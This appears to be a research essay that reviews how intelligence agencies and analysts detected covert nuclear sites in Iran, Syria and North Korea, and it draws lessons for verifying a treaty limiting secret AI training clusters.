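The visit showed how little the IAEA had known about what was inside the plant. One Vienna official had worried beforehand that the halls might be empty and ElBaradei would have nothing to say. Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003) describes a pilot plant where Iran had already installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, next to a main plant meant for over 50,000 machines. A US State Department official told Paul Kerr, an arms control analyst, that the IAEA's people were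 "taken aback". In Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006), Kerr thought it possible that US intelligence had also not known how far Iran had got, or had not passed on its concerns.

Based on these dates, the detection delay for the United States was between one and two years. The public waited about two years and four months for a correct identification. Iran had not yet started the pilot plant, so it produced no enriched uranium at Natanz during the delay.

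Building the plant in secret was not obviously illegal. The rule that applied to Iran at the time required it to submit design information only 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. Iran planned to start the pilot plant in June 2003. If the first uranium was due to arrive then, Iran had to submit the information by around December 2002, the month the pictures appeared on CNN.

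### Who supplied the exiles?

President George W. Bush credited a dissident group with the discovery, and many accounts still do. CIA director George Tenet said it was "flat wrong" that the exiles had surprised his analysts. Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* also cites Secretary of State Colin Powell, who said in March 2003 that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA. Tenet and Powell both had an interest in defending their government's record. Hibbs's report is better evidence because it appeared before most of this argument began and because ElBaradei confirmed part of it. The United States very likely knew about Natanz before the press conference.

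The source of the NCRI's information is still disputed. Lewis believes that someone leaked the American findings to the group, which then garbled them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports that Israeli intelligence is widely believed to have supplied the information, but that belief alone is weak evidence. The NCRI credited its members and sources inside Iran.

Hassan Rowhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, gave another account in a 2004 speech. He said that the exiles had gone to the area, taken photographs and got information from people by telephone. He also said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic agency had separately spied for other countries and photographed the digging. Rowhani may not have known whether a foreign intelligence service had given the exiles information, so his account does not rule out a leak. The mistake about fuel production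 does not settle the question either, since it could equally have come from a garbled briefing or from an observer who could not get past the fence.

The NCRI's later record suggests that it was not a reliable source. It named an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, as a secret nuclear site. IAEA inspectors visited three locations there, saw no work they could link directly to enrichment, and took environmental samples that contained no sign of nuclear material. An agency official later told Kerr that none of the group's reports since Natanz had led to conclusive evidence. Kolahdouz looks like a false alarm, but inspectors could check it fairly easily because Iran let them in.

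### Fordow, a tunnel among many

Fordow is inside a mountain on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, about 20 kilometres north of Qom. After the plant's existence became public, *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) compiled the commercial images that anyone could have bought while Iran was building it.

| Date of image | What was visible |
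|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| June 2004 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of excavated earth |
| March 2005 | Little change |
| January 2006 | Little change |
| June 2007 | Large stocks of building material by the entrances, and possibly cement |
| January 2009 | Much more construction and excavation |
| September 2009 | Covers over the entrances and the new excavation |

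Brannan concluded that Iran had probably dug the first tunnels for something else and started turning them into an enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007. The IAEA's commercial images roughly fit this, showing construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

When the Fordow plant became public in September 2009, US officials told reporters that they had been aware of the site "for the past several years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. Being aware of the site is different from knowing that it was an enrichment plant. Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009), a sceptical account, describes Fordow as one of many places that US intelligence watched constantly because they had tunnels. It cites an intelligence source familiar with the full, unpublished US estimate of 2007, who said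 that the estimate contained no evidence of a second enrichment site. It also reports that a senior official conceded that analysts had not seen construction consistent with such a plant until early 2009.

The US government's talking points are compatible with this. In a diplomatic cable that Scoop published, officials were to tell other governments that information developed "earlier this year" had increased American confidence that the site was for enrichment. So analysts had known about the tunnel for years before they were confident of what Iran was building in it. Detection took between a year and a half and three years from the start of the enrichment work.

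The Americans did not explain what had made them more confident, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) offers a clue. It reports that several member states had given the agency extensive details of the plant's design, which matched what inspectors later found. A satellite cannot photograph the design of a hall inside a mountain, so the details probably came from people, documents or intercepted communications. The cable also described the site as unknown to all but the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which suggests that few people inside the organisation could have supplied this information.

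Iran revealed the Fordow plant to the IAEA in a letter of 21 September 2009. US officials believed it did so because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. The United States, Britain and France published their own findings four days later. They had planned to withhold these until talks with Iran began, so the date of disclosure is weak evidence of when they identified the site.

Inspectors entered Fordow on 26 October, five weeks after the letter. They went through every area, photographed the pipework and took environmental samples. The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. Iran had installed the mounting pads and main pipes but no centrifuges, and planned to start operating the plant in 2011. A building outside the tunnels held transformers and water chillers.

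The number of centrifuges at Fordow became evidence in a dispute over Iran's intent. The American cable asserted that 3,000 centrifuges could not regularly refuel civilian power stations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that US intelligence judged they could produce enough material for one or two weapons a year. Iran replied that Fordow was a reserve plant, meant to continue enrichment if Natanz was bombed, and that it would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. A small, protected plant is consistent with either explanation. The number of centrifuges could not settle the dispute, and the IAEA asked to see the project manager, the designers and the original drawings.

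### When did Iran have to declare Fordow?

After Natanz was found, Iran agreed in 2003 to a stricter reporting rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In March 2007 Iran announced a return to the old rule, which required the information only 180 days before a facility first received nuclear material. Iran planned to start operating Fordow in 2011, so its letter of September 2009 would have met the old deadline by months.

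The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the new rule by itself. If it could, whether Iran had broken the rule depended on whether it decided to build Fordow before or after March 2007. Iran said its civil defence organisation had prepared the site as one of several emergency centres before handing it over to the atomic energy organisation in the second half of 2007. US officials maintained that construction had begun before March, but Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports that they refused to give specifics. Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* cites the Fordo village website, which dated the start of construction to 2006.

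Satellite pictures could not resolve this, because Brannan's window of January 2006 to June 2007 includes March 2007. The June 2007 image shows building material already there before the second half of the year, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's account. But Iran could say that the material was for the earlier emergency centre, and the image does not show what it was for. Member states told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006. This was more relevant, but it came from intelligence, and Iran disputed the chronology.

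The IAEA did not need to settle when Iran made its decision. It found that even if Iran had decided in late 2007, waiting until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations, because the stricter rule still applied.

Natanz was easier to analyze from images than Fordow because Iran dug it from above. The halls were open to the sky for months, and images from that period permanently record their location. More than twenty years later, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, laid such an image over one of the bomb damage and concluded that American bombs had probably gone straight into the enrichment hall. Fordow's halls were never exposed in this way, so images showed when Iran was digging and how much material it brought in, but could not have revealed the 16 cascades.

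### After June 2025: known places, unknown contents

For more than fifteen years after Iran revealed Fordow, inspectors could visit both plants, and for part of that time the 2015 nuclear deal also let them monitor centrifuge parts and uranium supplies. They lost most of their remaining access in 2025. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an inspection. Israel attacked Iran the next day, before inspectors could visit the new plant. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

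Some inspectors came back. By late February 2026, Iran had let them into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, but it gave them no access to the damaged ones. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war that had not formally ended by late November. In the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station in Iran, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

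The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. The agency can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. It does not know how many centrifuges Iran has either, because inspectors have not had access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

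With this material, Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a much smaller plant than Fordow. Enriching it from 60% to 90%, with 20% left in the tails, would take about 56 SWU for 25 kilograms of product, compared with 4,800 SWU from natural uranium. The entire stock would yield ten such lots for about 560 SWU, which roughly 110 P-2 centrifuges could do in a year. A real plant would need more centrifuges, because this calculation assumes an ideal cascade with no losses, but it could still fit in part of a tunnel dug for another purpose.

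#### Isfahan

The Isfahan tunnels run under a mountain just north of the city's nuclear complex and have three entrances. Before the war, the IAEA knew that Iran stored uranium there, including some enriched to 60%. In June 2025, the United States hit the entrances with cruise missiles but did not try to bomb the halls. Nobody outside Iran can say how much damage there is inside.

Analysts have many pictures of the entrances. In one from 9 June 2025, four days before the first attack, a flatbed truck carrying 18 large sealed barrels stands outside. For *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*, Balluffier (2026) consulted experts about the picture. Some thought the barrels might hold highly enriched uranium, while others suggested that Iran might have staged the scene to send a signal or to deceive. By November 2025, Albright and colleagues could see that Iran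 had cleared the northern entrance and apparently built thick barriers in front of it, so that a cruise missile could no longer fly straight in. They took this as a sign that something very valuable was inside, perhaps the uranium, the new enrichment plant, or both.

That is a reasonable guess, but the IAEA has not been able to confirm it. The agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in early 2026 and asked to inspect them. Iran answered that both the tunnels and the new plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) acknowledges that without access the agency cannot confirm the purpose of similar activity at Natanz and Fordow.

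Iran has declared the new plant, but inspectors still cannot find it. Albright and colleagues place it in the tunnels, as does Rodgers in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*. The IAEA has not endorsed that location. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that, as late as 13 November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

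#### Pickaxe Mountain

The location of the underground site at Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile south of Natanz, has never been in doubt. In July 2020 a fire, probably sabotage, destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. The head of Iran's nuclear programme announced that Iran would build a larger one "in the heart of the mountain" nearby, and construction began that year. Albright and colleagues estimated from the likely size of the halls that the site could also hold an enrichment plant. Beside the halls is a set of tunnels from 2007. Iran has never said why it built them. They were apparently dormant for more than a decade before Iran slowly brought them back into use.

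In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) reviewed six years of satellite images of the mountain for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Road activity was higher in 2026 than in any earlier year. Iran had reinforced the entrances, paved the roads inside the site and levelled the heaps of excavated rock. It kept building after promising, in a 17 June memorandum with the United States, to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme.

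None of this established what the site was for, which mattered most to governments. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain, and the images could neither support nor refute that. Bermudez doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there yet, because so much construction was still going on. In 2025, Rodgers had set out three possibilities: the assembly hall that Iran announced, a wider role that might include working uranium metal, or a secret enrichment plant. The 2026 images did not rule out any of them.

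Even the depth is uncertain. Some analysts have estimated 80 to 100 metres from the volume of rock Iran removed, but a tunnel that slopes down produces as much rock as a level one of the same size, so the volume doesn't show how deep Iran dug. At Fordow, by contrast, the Americans aimed 12 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs at a ventilation shaft leading to the centrifuge hall. Bermudez infers from the precision of the attack that they had a great deal of information about the interior, possibly including blueprints.

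Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, made the same point about the limits of satellite images in September 2025 and called for IAEA inspectors to check in person. His government has not let them in. The agency has asked for information and access, and CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) cites a CSIS finding that Iran has reportedly never replied. President Trump threatened to bomb the mountain in July 2026. In late November he again promised to hit it in any new attack, and said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there.

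In the same week, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security published images of another site, near Behjatabad, about halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that visible construction began in December 2025. By 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The Institute would not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at another think tank, thought the tunnels looked like those of Iran's missile bases but said it was too early to tell. Fordow must have looked much the same in 2004. Outsiders located the Behjatabad site within a year of visible construction starting, but nobody has identified its purpose, so the detection delay has not ended.

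### Applying this to a hidden cluster

The delays in finding Natanz and Fordow did little harm because Iran was slow to finish the plants. Western governments identified Fordow about two years before it was due to start operating, but they might have less time to find an AI cluster. In roughly a month of operation, about 1,000 H100s could complete a training run that violates the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. If builders can install the chips faster than Iran equipped Fordow, a search as slow as the one for Fordow would end only after the training run had finished.

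Knowing that a building holds AI chips would also prove less than knowing that it holds centrifuges. Centrifuges in an undeclared hall are strong evidence of what the owner is doing, and inspectors can check their arrangement and swab the pipes for enriched uranium. Analysts may be able to estimate how many chips a building could run from its power supply and cooling equipment, which they cannot do for centrifuges in a tunnel. In 2025 Albright and colleagues could tell that Natanz was idle, partly because Iran had scattered at least 19 of the site's chillers around the grounds. But because the same chips can do lawful or unlawful work, analysts with a correct count still would not know whether the chips were serving customers or training a banned model.

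Fordow also drew attention because it was a tunnel on a military base in a country that foreign intelligence services already watched closely. A cluster in a business park would not stand out that way. Its owner could hide it underground, but analysts have learned from Iran to watch for that kind of digging, and the owner would still have to get rid of several megawatts of heat. Because Iran was under unusual scrutiny, its two plants are weak evidence of how quickly anyone would find a cluster in a larger country with less of a reputation for hiding things.

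The dispute over Code 3.1 applies more directly to AI. Any AI treaty would have to specify when an owner must declare a cluster. If the duty began only when the chips arrived or the first large training run was about to start, a state could lawfully build the hall, substation and cooling plant in secret, much as Iran claimed its secret construction at Fordow was lawful. Outsiders who spotted the work could not cite a violation. If the duty began with the decision to build, an undeclared construction site would itself be a violation, although inspectors might still have to prove when the owner made that decision.

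## Syria: how the reactor at al-Kibar was identified

Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Dair Alzour. Any satellite could photograph the building, and a reactor is normally far easier to recognise than a centrifuge plant. Syria still kept the building's purpose hidden for years, as Iran did with the tunnel that analysts watched at Fordow. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) uses satellite images to date the start of construction to between 26 April and 4 August 2001. In the spring of 2007, US intelligence concluded that the building was a reactor, after a detection delay of almost six years. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly ready to start.

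Much of the public account comes from a press briefing that US officials gave on 24 April 2008. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes the Syrian reactor as a copy of North Korea's at Yongbyon in all but the details. This type of reactor uses carbon dioxide as a coolant and graphite blocks to slow its neutrons. It runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, estimated from the building's size that the reactor would produce 20 to 25 megawatts of heat and about one weapon's worth of plutonium a year.

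### A reactor without the usual features

While Syria was building its reactor, the one at Yongbyon had a tall, thin stack, which vented carbon dioxide from the cooling circuit, and a squat cooling tower, which released the heat. Its main hall rose above the rest of the building, giving it a recognisable outline. None of these features was visible at al-Kibar.

Syria hid the reactor building's outline by adding a light roof and thin curtain walls once the main hall was finished, turning it into a plain box about 47 metres on a side. Much of the reactor was below ground. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), a blog post that reproduces a Washington Post article, summarises a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, which inferred underground chambers tens of metres deep, with room for the reactor, a reserve water tank and pools for spent fuel.

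The Euphrates made a cooling tower unnecessary. Pipes ran from the river up a canyon to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent water from the tank through heat exchangers in the reactor building, and a separate pipe would have carried the hot water back to the river. The builders also hid the ventilation. Air entered through louvres along one wall, and US experts thought that Syria could have pushed a small stack through the false roof after the reactor started. In *Syria's Short Stack* (Acton, 2008), the physicist James Acton admits that he was wrong to argue that the building, if it was a reactor, could not be close to completion without a stack.

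No power lines led out of the site because the reactor was not designed to generate electricity. Its pumps needed electricity, but Syria appears to have buried the cables in trenches, and IAEA inspectors later found buried high-voltage equipment.

According to *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019), the site also had no visible security and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, though valuable military sites usually have both. The building, which Israeli intelligence called "the Cube", lay in a ravine out of sight of the nearest roads. It was meant to pass for an old Ottoman fort, with rubble and wandering animals around it. A missile battery would have given some protection against an air raid, but it would also have shown foreign analysts that the building mattered.

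### From North Korean visitors to a building

The first lead came from human sources in 2001, when the United States obtained information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. In light of this, analysts reread older reports that they had not understood and concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. By 2003 analysts judged that the dealings were probably nuclear, because of who was involved, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

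Reports in 2005 pointed to a joint project somewhere in the Dair Alzour region. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large building under construction that they could not identify. They then checked older images, an approach that had worked well at Natanz, but the only good ones showed the building with its exterior already complete. Albright and Brannan suggest that no good image showed the inside because the roof could go on early. The North Korean method is to build up the reactor vessel gradually in place, so no large crane is needed to lower in a finished one.

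Analysts knew of a suspicious building in a suspicious region for a year or more without knowing its purpose. In a speech that Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes, Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, acknowledged that a report from a foreign partner first identified the reactor. But he thought analysts would soon have worked it out anyway, because the pipes Syria laid for a massive cooling system in the spring of 2007 would have left "little doubt" that the building was a reactor.

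Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the post, distrusts accounts in which an agency praises its own work. Albright and Brannan provide some outside support for Hayden's point about the cooling system. They compared an image from 10 August 2007, which shows a pump station on the riverbank, with an older one that does not. They thought that without the pump station the site's purpose would have been very difficult to interpret. However, they would have had more help than the CIA's analysts, because when they recognised the building in October 2007 they already knew that Israel had bombed something in Syria and that newspapers were calling it a reactor.

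Even if Hayden was right, waiting for the pipes would have left far less time than the roughly two years at Fordow. US officials said that once Syria finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house in early August, there was nothing more for satellites to see before the reactor started. Testing might have taken a few more weeks or months.

Lewis also wondered whether North Korea's help had been worth it to Syria. The North Koreans may have supplied know-how that Syria could have obtained less conspicuously, and their visits drew attention to the project. That seems right about the search, since US analysts might otherwise have had no reason to search images of that stretch of desert.

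### Photographs from inside

In the spring of 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken over a period of time with a handheld camera, inside and outside the building. Officials would not say where the photographs came from. Albright and Brannan cite an ABC News report that Israel had recruited a spy to photograph the site from the ground.

Photographs like these are of little use unless analysts can prove which building they show. At the briefing, an intelligence official explained that analysts had matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in the satellite images. They could also follow the interior from one photograph to the next, from a crawlspace near the reactor to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct that came out through the window. The satellite images showed the same duct at the same window. Some of the photographs were taken before the false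 walls went up, so they showed the shape that Syria later covered up.

One photograph showed a steel liner for the reactor vessel, wrapped in small water pipes to protect the surrounding concrete from heat. Another showed the liner in place. A third showed the top of the vessel, where vertical tubes for control rods and fuel formed almost the same pattern as at Yongbyon. Analysts used these details to build a three-dimensional computer model of the plant.

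The analysts also tested other explanations, listing the evidence against each. An oil-fired power station would have needed turbines and fuel storage. A water-treatment or irrigation plant would have needed pipes leading away to its users. Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The analysts found it harder to rule out that North Korea was building the reactor for itself, to replace the one at Yongbyon that it had promised to shut down, but they decided that the reactor was for Syria.

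### How sure the agencies were

US intelligence gave the president four conclusions, each with its own level of confidence at the time of the strike.

| Conclusion | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts, visits and purchases |
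| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | Resemblance to Yongbyon, a cargo shipment, North Koreans in the region |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use for the plutonium |

The third rating went up after the strike, partly because a senior North Korean delegation travelled to Syria soon afterwards. The officials stressed that only North Korea had built this type of reactor in the previous 35 years. This suggests North Korean involvement, but a reporter at the briefing pointed out that the underlying British design had been available for decades. The officials had no photograph of North Koreans at the site. Their best picture showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant beside the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, somewhere in Syria.

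The officials said they believed the fourth conclusion, but they rated their confidence in it "low" because they had little direct evidence. In particular, they had not found a plant to reprocess the spent fuel, like the one next to the reactor at Yongbyon. An official said there was no such plant in the region of al-Kibar and agreed that the project made no sense without one.

The lack of a known reprocessing plant was only weak evidence that the reactor had a peaceful purpose. The reactor had never run, so there was no spent fuel to reprocess, and Syria could have built a plant later or somewhere else. A search for krypton-85, a gas that reprocessing releases, could not have found a plant that was not yet working. The officials also had nothing to share about where Syria would get its uranium fuel.

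### The strike and what Syria removed

After the raid, Syria removed equipment from the ruins at night and under tarpaulins. It blew up the ruins on 10 October 2007 and had buried them by the end of the month. It later put up a metal building on the site and connected the pumps there to a water-treatment plant about five kilometres away.

As the demolition removed the building's light walls, satellite images briefly showed the heavy concrete parts that remained. The reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for spent fuel all matched the computer model. But only governments with their own satellites had clear pictures of this. The first commercial image from after the raid that the IAEA could obtain was dated 24 October, by which time Syria had levelled much of the site. For the weeks before that, the agency had to rely on images from member states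 and a radar image that it bought.

Albright and Brannan had meanwhile found the building by searching a commercial image of eastern Syria, and they published it as a possible reactor in late October. The US government said nothing in public for another six months. A senior official explained that Washington had feared publicity would provoke Syria to retaliate against Israel. The IAEA received the allegation only in April 2008, seven months after the building was destroyed. The agency complained that the late information and the use of force had severely hampered its work.

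### What inspectors could still prove

Inspectors visited al-Kibar on 23 June 2008. Their samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria said the particles must have come from the Israeli missiles, and noted that one sample had three particles while four others from within 30 metres had none.

The uranium particles did not prove that the building was a reactor. By the Americans' account, Syria had not yet loaded the reactor with fuel, so running it could not explain the particles. In November 2008 the IAEA said that it could not exclude a non-nuclear use for the building.

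In May 2011 the IAEA went further, judging in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency thought it improbable that the particles had come from missiles, given their form and distribution, but never established their source. The water system was stronger evidence. Its pumps could cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, and its pipes carried river water to the building and back to a point downstream. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied the water-treatment plant, but they had not been connected to it before the raid. Syria also said the building was for missiles, but a missile building would not have needed so much water.

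Purchase records added to the case. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the raid, the commission cancelled the remaining deliveries. Barite has many lawful uses, and the IAEA said only that it could not rule out a nuclear one.

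Syria would not let the IAEA visit three other sites that member states had linked to the reactor, so the agency could not assess them. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at these sites shortly after the agency asked for access in 2008.

### What the new government showed them

Inspectors eventually sampled those three places in 2024. Shetty (2025) reports that they found processed uranium at one of them, some of it consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Far more became known after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new authorities wrote to the IAEA about a site it had not known of, and inspectors visited it in August.

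Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to Al-Monitor (2026), 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. The fuel came from a plant in Syria, a source US officials could not identify in 2008. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that one of the three related sites was connected with "planned reprocessing activities". If the reprocessing was only planned, that would explain why American analysts had found no reprocessing plant. At al-Kibar itself, excavators uncovered cooling equipment that the agency found consistent with a reactor.

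Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching one suspected store, known as Site 99, for two years. This surveillance did not necessarily reveal what the store held. Shortly before the IAEA announced its findings, US officials were still describing the newly declared material as uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

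The IAEA's board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026. The agency's report kept the words "very likely" (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, was blunter and called the reactor "almost completed", but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The Institute for Science and International Security objects that the full scope of the reprocessing project and North Korea's role remain unexplained (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). US intelligence was least confident about these two subjects in 2007.

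### Could a cluster hide the same way?

Al-Kibar never produced any heat that had to be disguised, because Israel destroyed the reactor before it ran. At its full power of 25 megawatts, the reactor would have warmed about 600 litres of water a second by 10°C. That heat would have raised the temperature of a river carrying 300 cubic metres a second by only 0.02°C once mixed in, but the water near the outlet would have been noticeably warmer, and a satellite with a good thermal sensor might have detected it.

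An AI cluster of roughly 17,000 to 25,000 H100s would give off as much heat as the al-Kibar reactor while running. Its owner could also send the heat into a river, but would have to bring in or generate all 25 megawatts as electricity. Al-Kibar needed electricity only for pumps and other equipment, because a reactor's heat comes from fuel, which arrives by truck. Burying the last stretch of cable would not hide the supply at its source. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need only about a twentieth of that power and would be much easier to disguise.

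Analysts would also learn less from photographs of an AI cluster than they did from the photographs that exposed al-Kibar. Reactor vessels and control-rod tubes have no use outside a reactor, which is why the United States was so confident that al-Kibar was one, whereas server racks look the same whatever the chips are computing.

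## North Korea: plants revealed late, a disputed site and a false alarm

North Korea makes both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so we can compare how well outsiders have tracked each. The plutonium comes from the reactor that Syria copied at al-Kibar. It is at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometres north of Pyongyang. No IAEA inspector has been in the country since April 2009, but the agency can still tell when the reactor is running, partly from the cooling water it discharges. In one year the agency counted eleven shutdowns of a few days each and one of up to 26 days, according to its report *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). In December 2023, ice melted and steam rose at the outflow of a newer reactor nearby, and the agency concluded that this reactor had started too.

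Analysts had followed the newer reactor almost from the first excavation. *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012) used images from September 2010 to November 2011 to track the containment building, the turbine hall and the buried cooling pipes. The images also showed what were probably parts of the pressure vessel lying on the ground.

The enrichment programme was much harder to follow. North Korea had at least one large centrifuge hall, and probably two, before any foreign expert saw an installed North Korean centrifuge.

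### What purchases had shown by 2002

North Korea began working on enrichment in the late 1980s, according to *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country. In the 1990s Pakistan supplied a few tens of centrifuges and a good deal of knowledge about making and running them, which Albright's *Revisiting Kangsong* (2018) calls a starter kit. Western governments closely watched what North Korea bought next, which was easier because the country often did not disguise the buyer. The purchases they saw peaked in 2002 and 2003, when North Korea acquired enough for roughly 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges.

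In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade, but it did not name a site. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) suggests that the assessment rested on attempts to import components, because US agencies did not yet suspect any particular building.

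North Korean officials acknowledged an enrichment programme in talks with the United States in 2002, then denied it the following August. By then the dispute had ended the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. IAEA inspectors, who had monitored the freeze continuously for eight years, lost access at the end of 2002. North Korea then extracted plutonium from fuel rods stored since 1994 and used it in a nuclear test. The Americans were right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, but they could not locate the enrichment plant, and confronting North Korea about it helped to end the monitoring of the known plutonium plants.

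The agencies later became less sure. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told a Senate committee that they had only moderate confidence that the enrichment programme still existed. They remained highly confident about the earlier purchases, but these could not show whether North Korea had got the machines to work. North Korea may already have had an enrichment plant by then. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) dates the completion of the country's first, at Kangson, to 2003.

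### The hall that Hecker saw

On 12 November 2010, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and two Stanford colleagues were at North Korea's Yongbyon complex when their hosts showed them more than a thousand centrifuges in two long, modern halls, which they viewed from an observation deck. On each of Hecker's six earlier trips, officials had denied that the country was enriching uranium. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, writes that he had expected a few small cascades at most.

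The chief process engineer said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. He said that work had begun in April 2009 and finished days before the visit. He also said the plant was making fuel for the new reactor, enriched to an average of 3.5%. Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. He calculated that they could produce up to 40 kilograms of HEU a year if North Korea rearranged them.

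He had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for metal fuel rods. North Korea had since changed it so much that he thought it was a new building and only worked out later that he had been there before.

Satellites had photographed the enrichment building too. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Imagery of Yongbyon Shows Construction Progress* (2010), dated 18 November, used an image from 4 November to describe the new reactor, whose frame was already visible. An image taken the same day showed the enrichment building, about 120 metres long with a bright blue roof. But the Institute pointed it out only after Hecker had described it, as Kyodo's *Satellite image shows suspected N. Korean uranium enrichment facility* (2010) reports.

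A new roof on an old factory has many possible explanations. North Korea had done much of the work under existing roofs, so a satellite never had a chance to photograph the layout, as one did at Natanz. It had also started the work just as it expelled the inspectors, who might have noticed builders gutting a workshop. The plant did not need much power either. At Habib's figure of 200 watts per machine, 2,000 centrifuges would draw about 400 kilowatts.

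Images did help to show that North Korea must have had another site. It had announced in September 2009 that its experimental enrichment had succeeded, but Milonopoulos and colleagues found that the workshop in a June 2009 image looked just as it had when the inspectors left. They concluded that North Korea had an undisclosed pilot plant elsewhere, because nobody could have gutted the workshop, fitted it out and enriched uranium there by September. This inference depended on dates and on North Korea's own statements, and it did not show where the other plant was.

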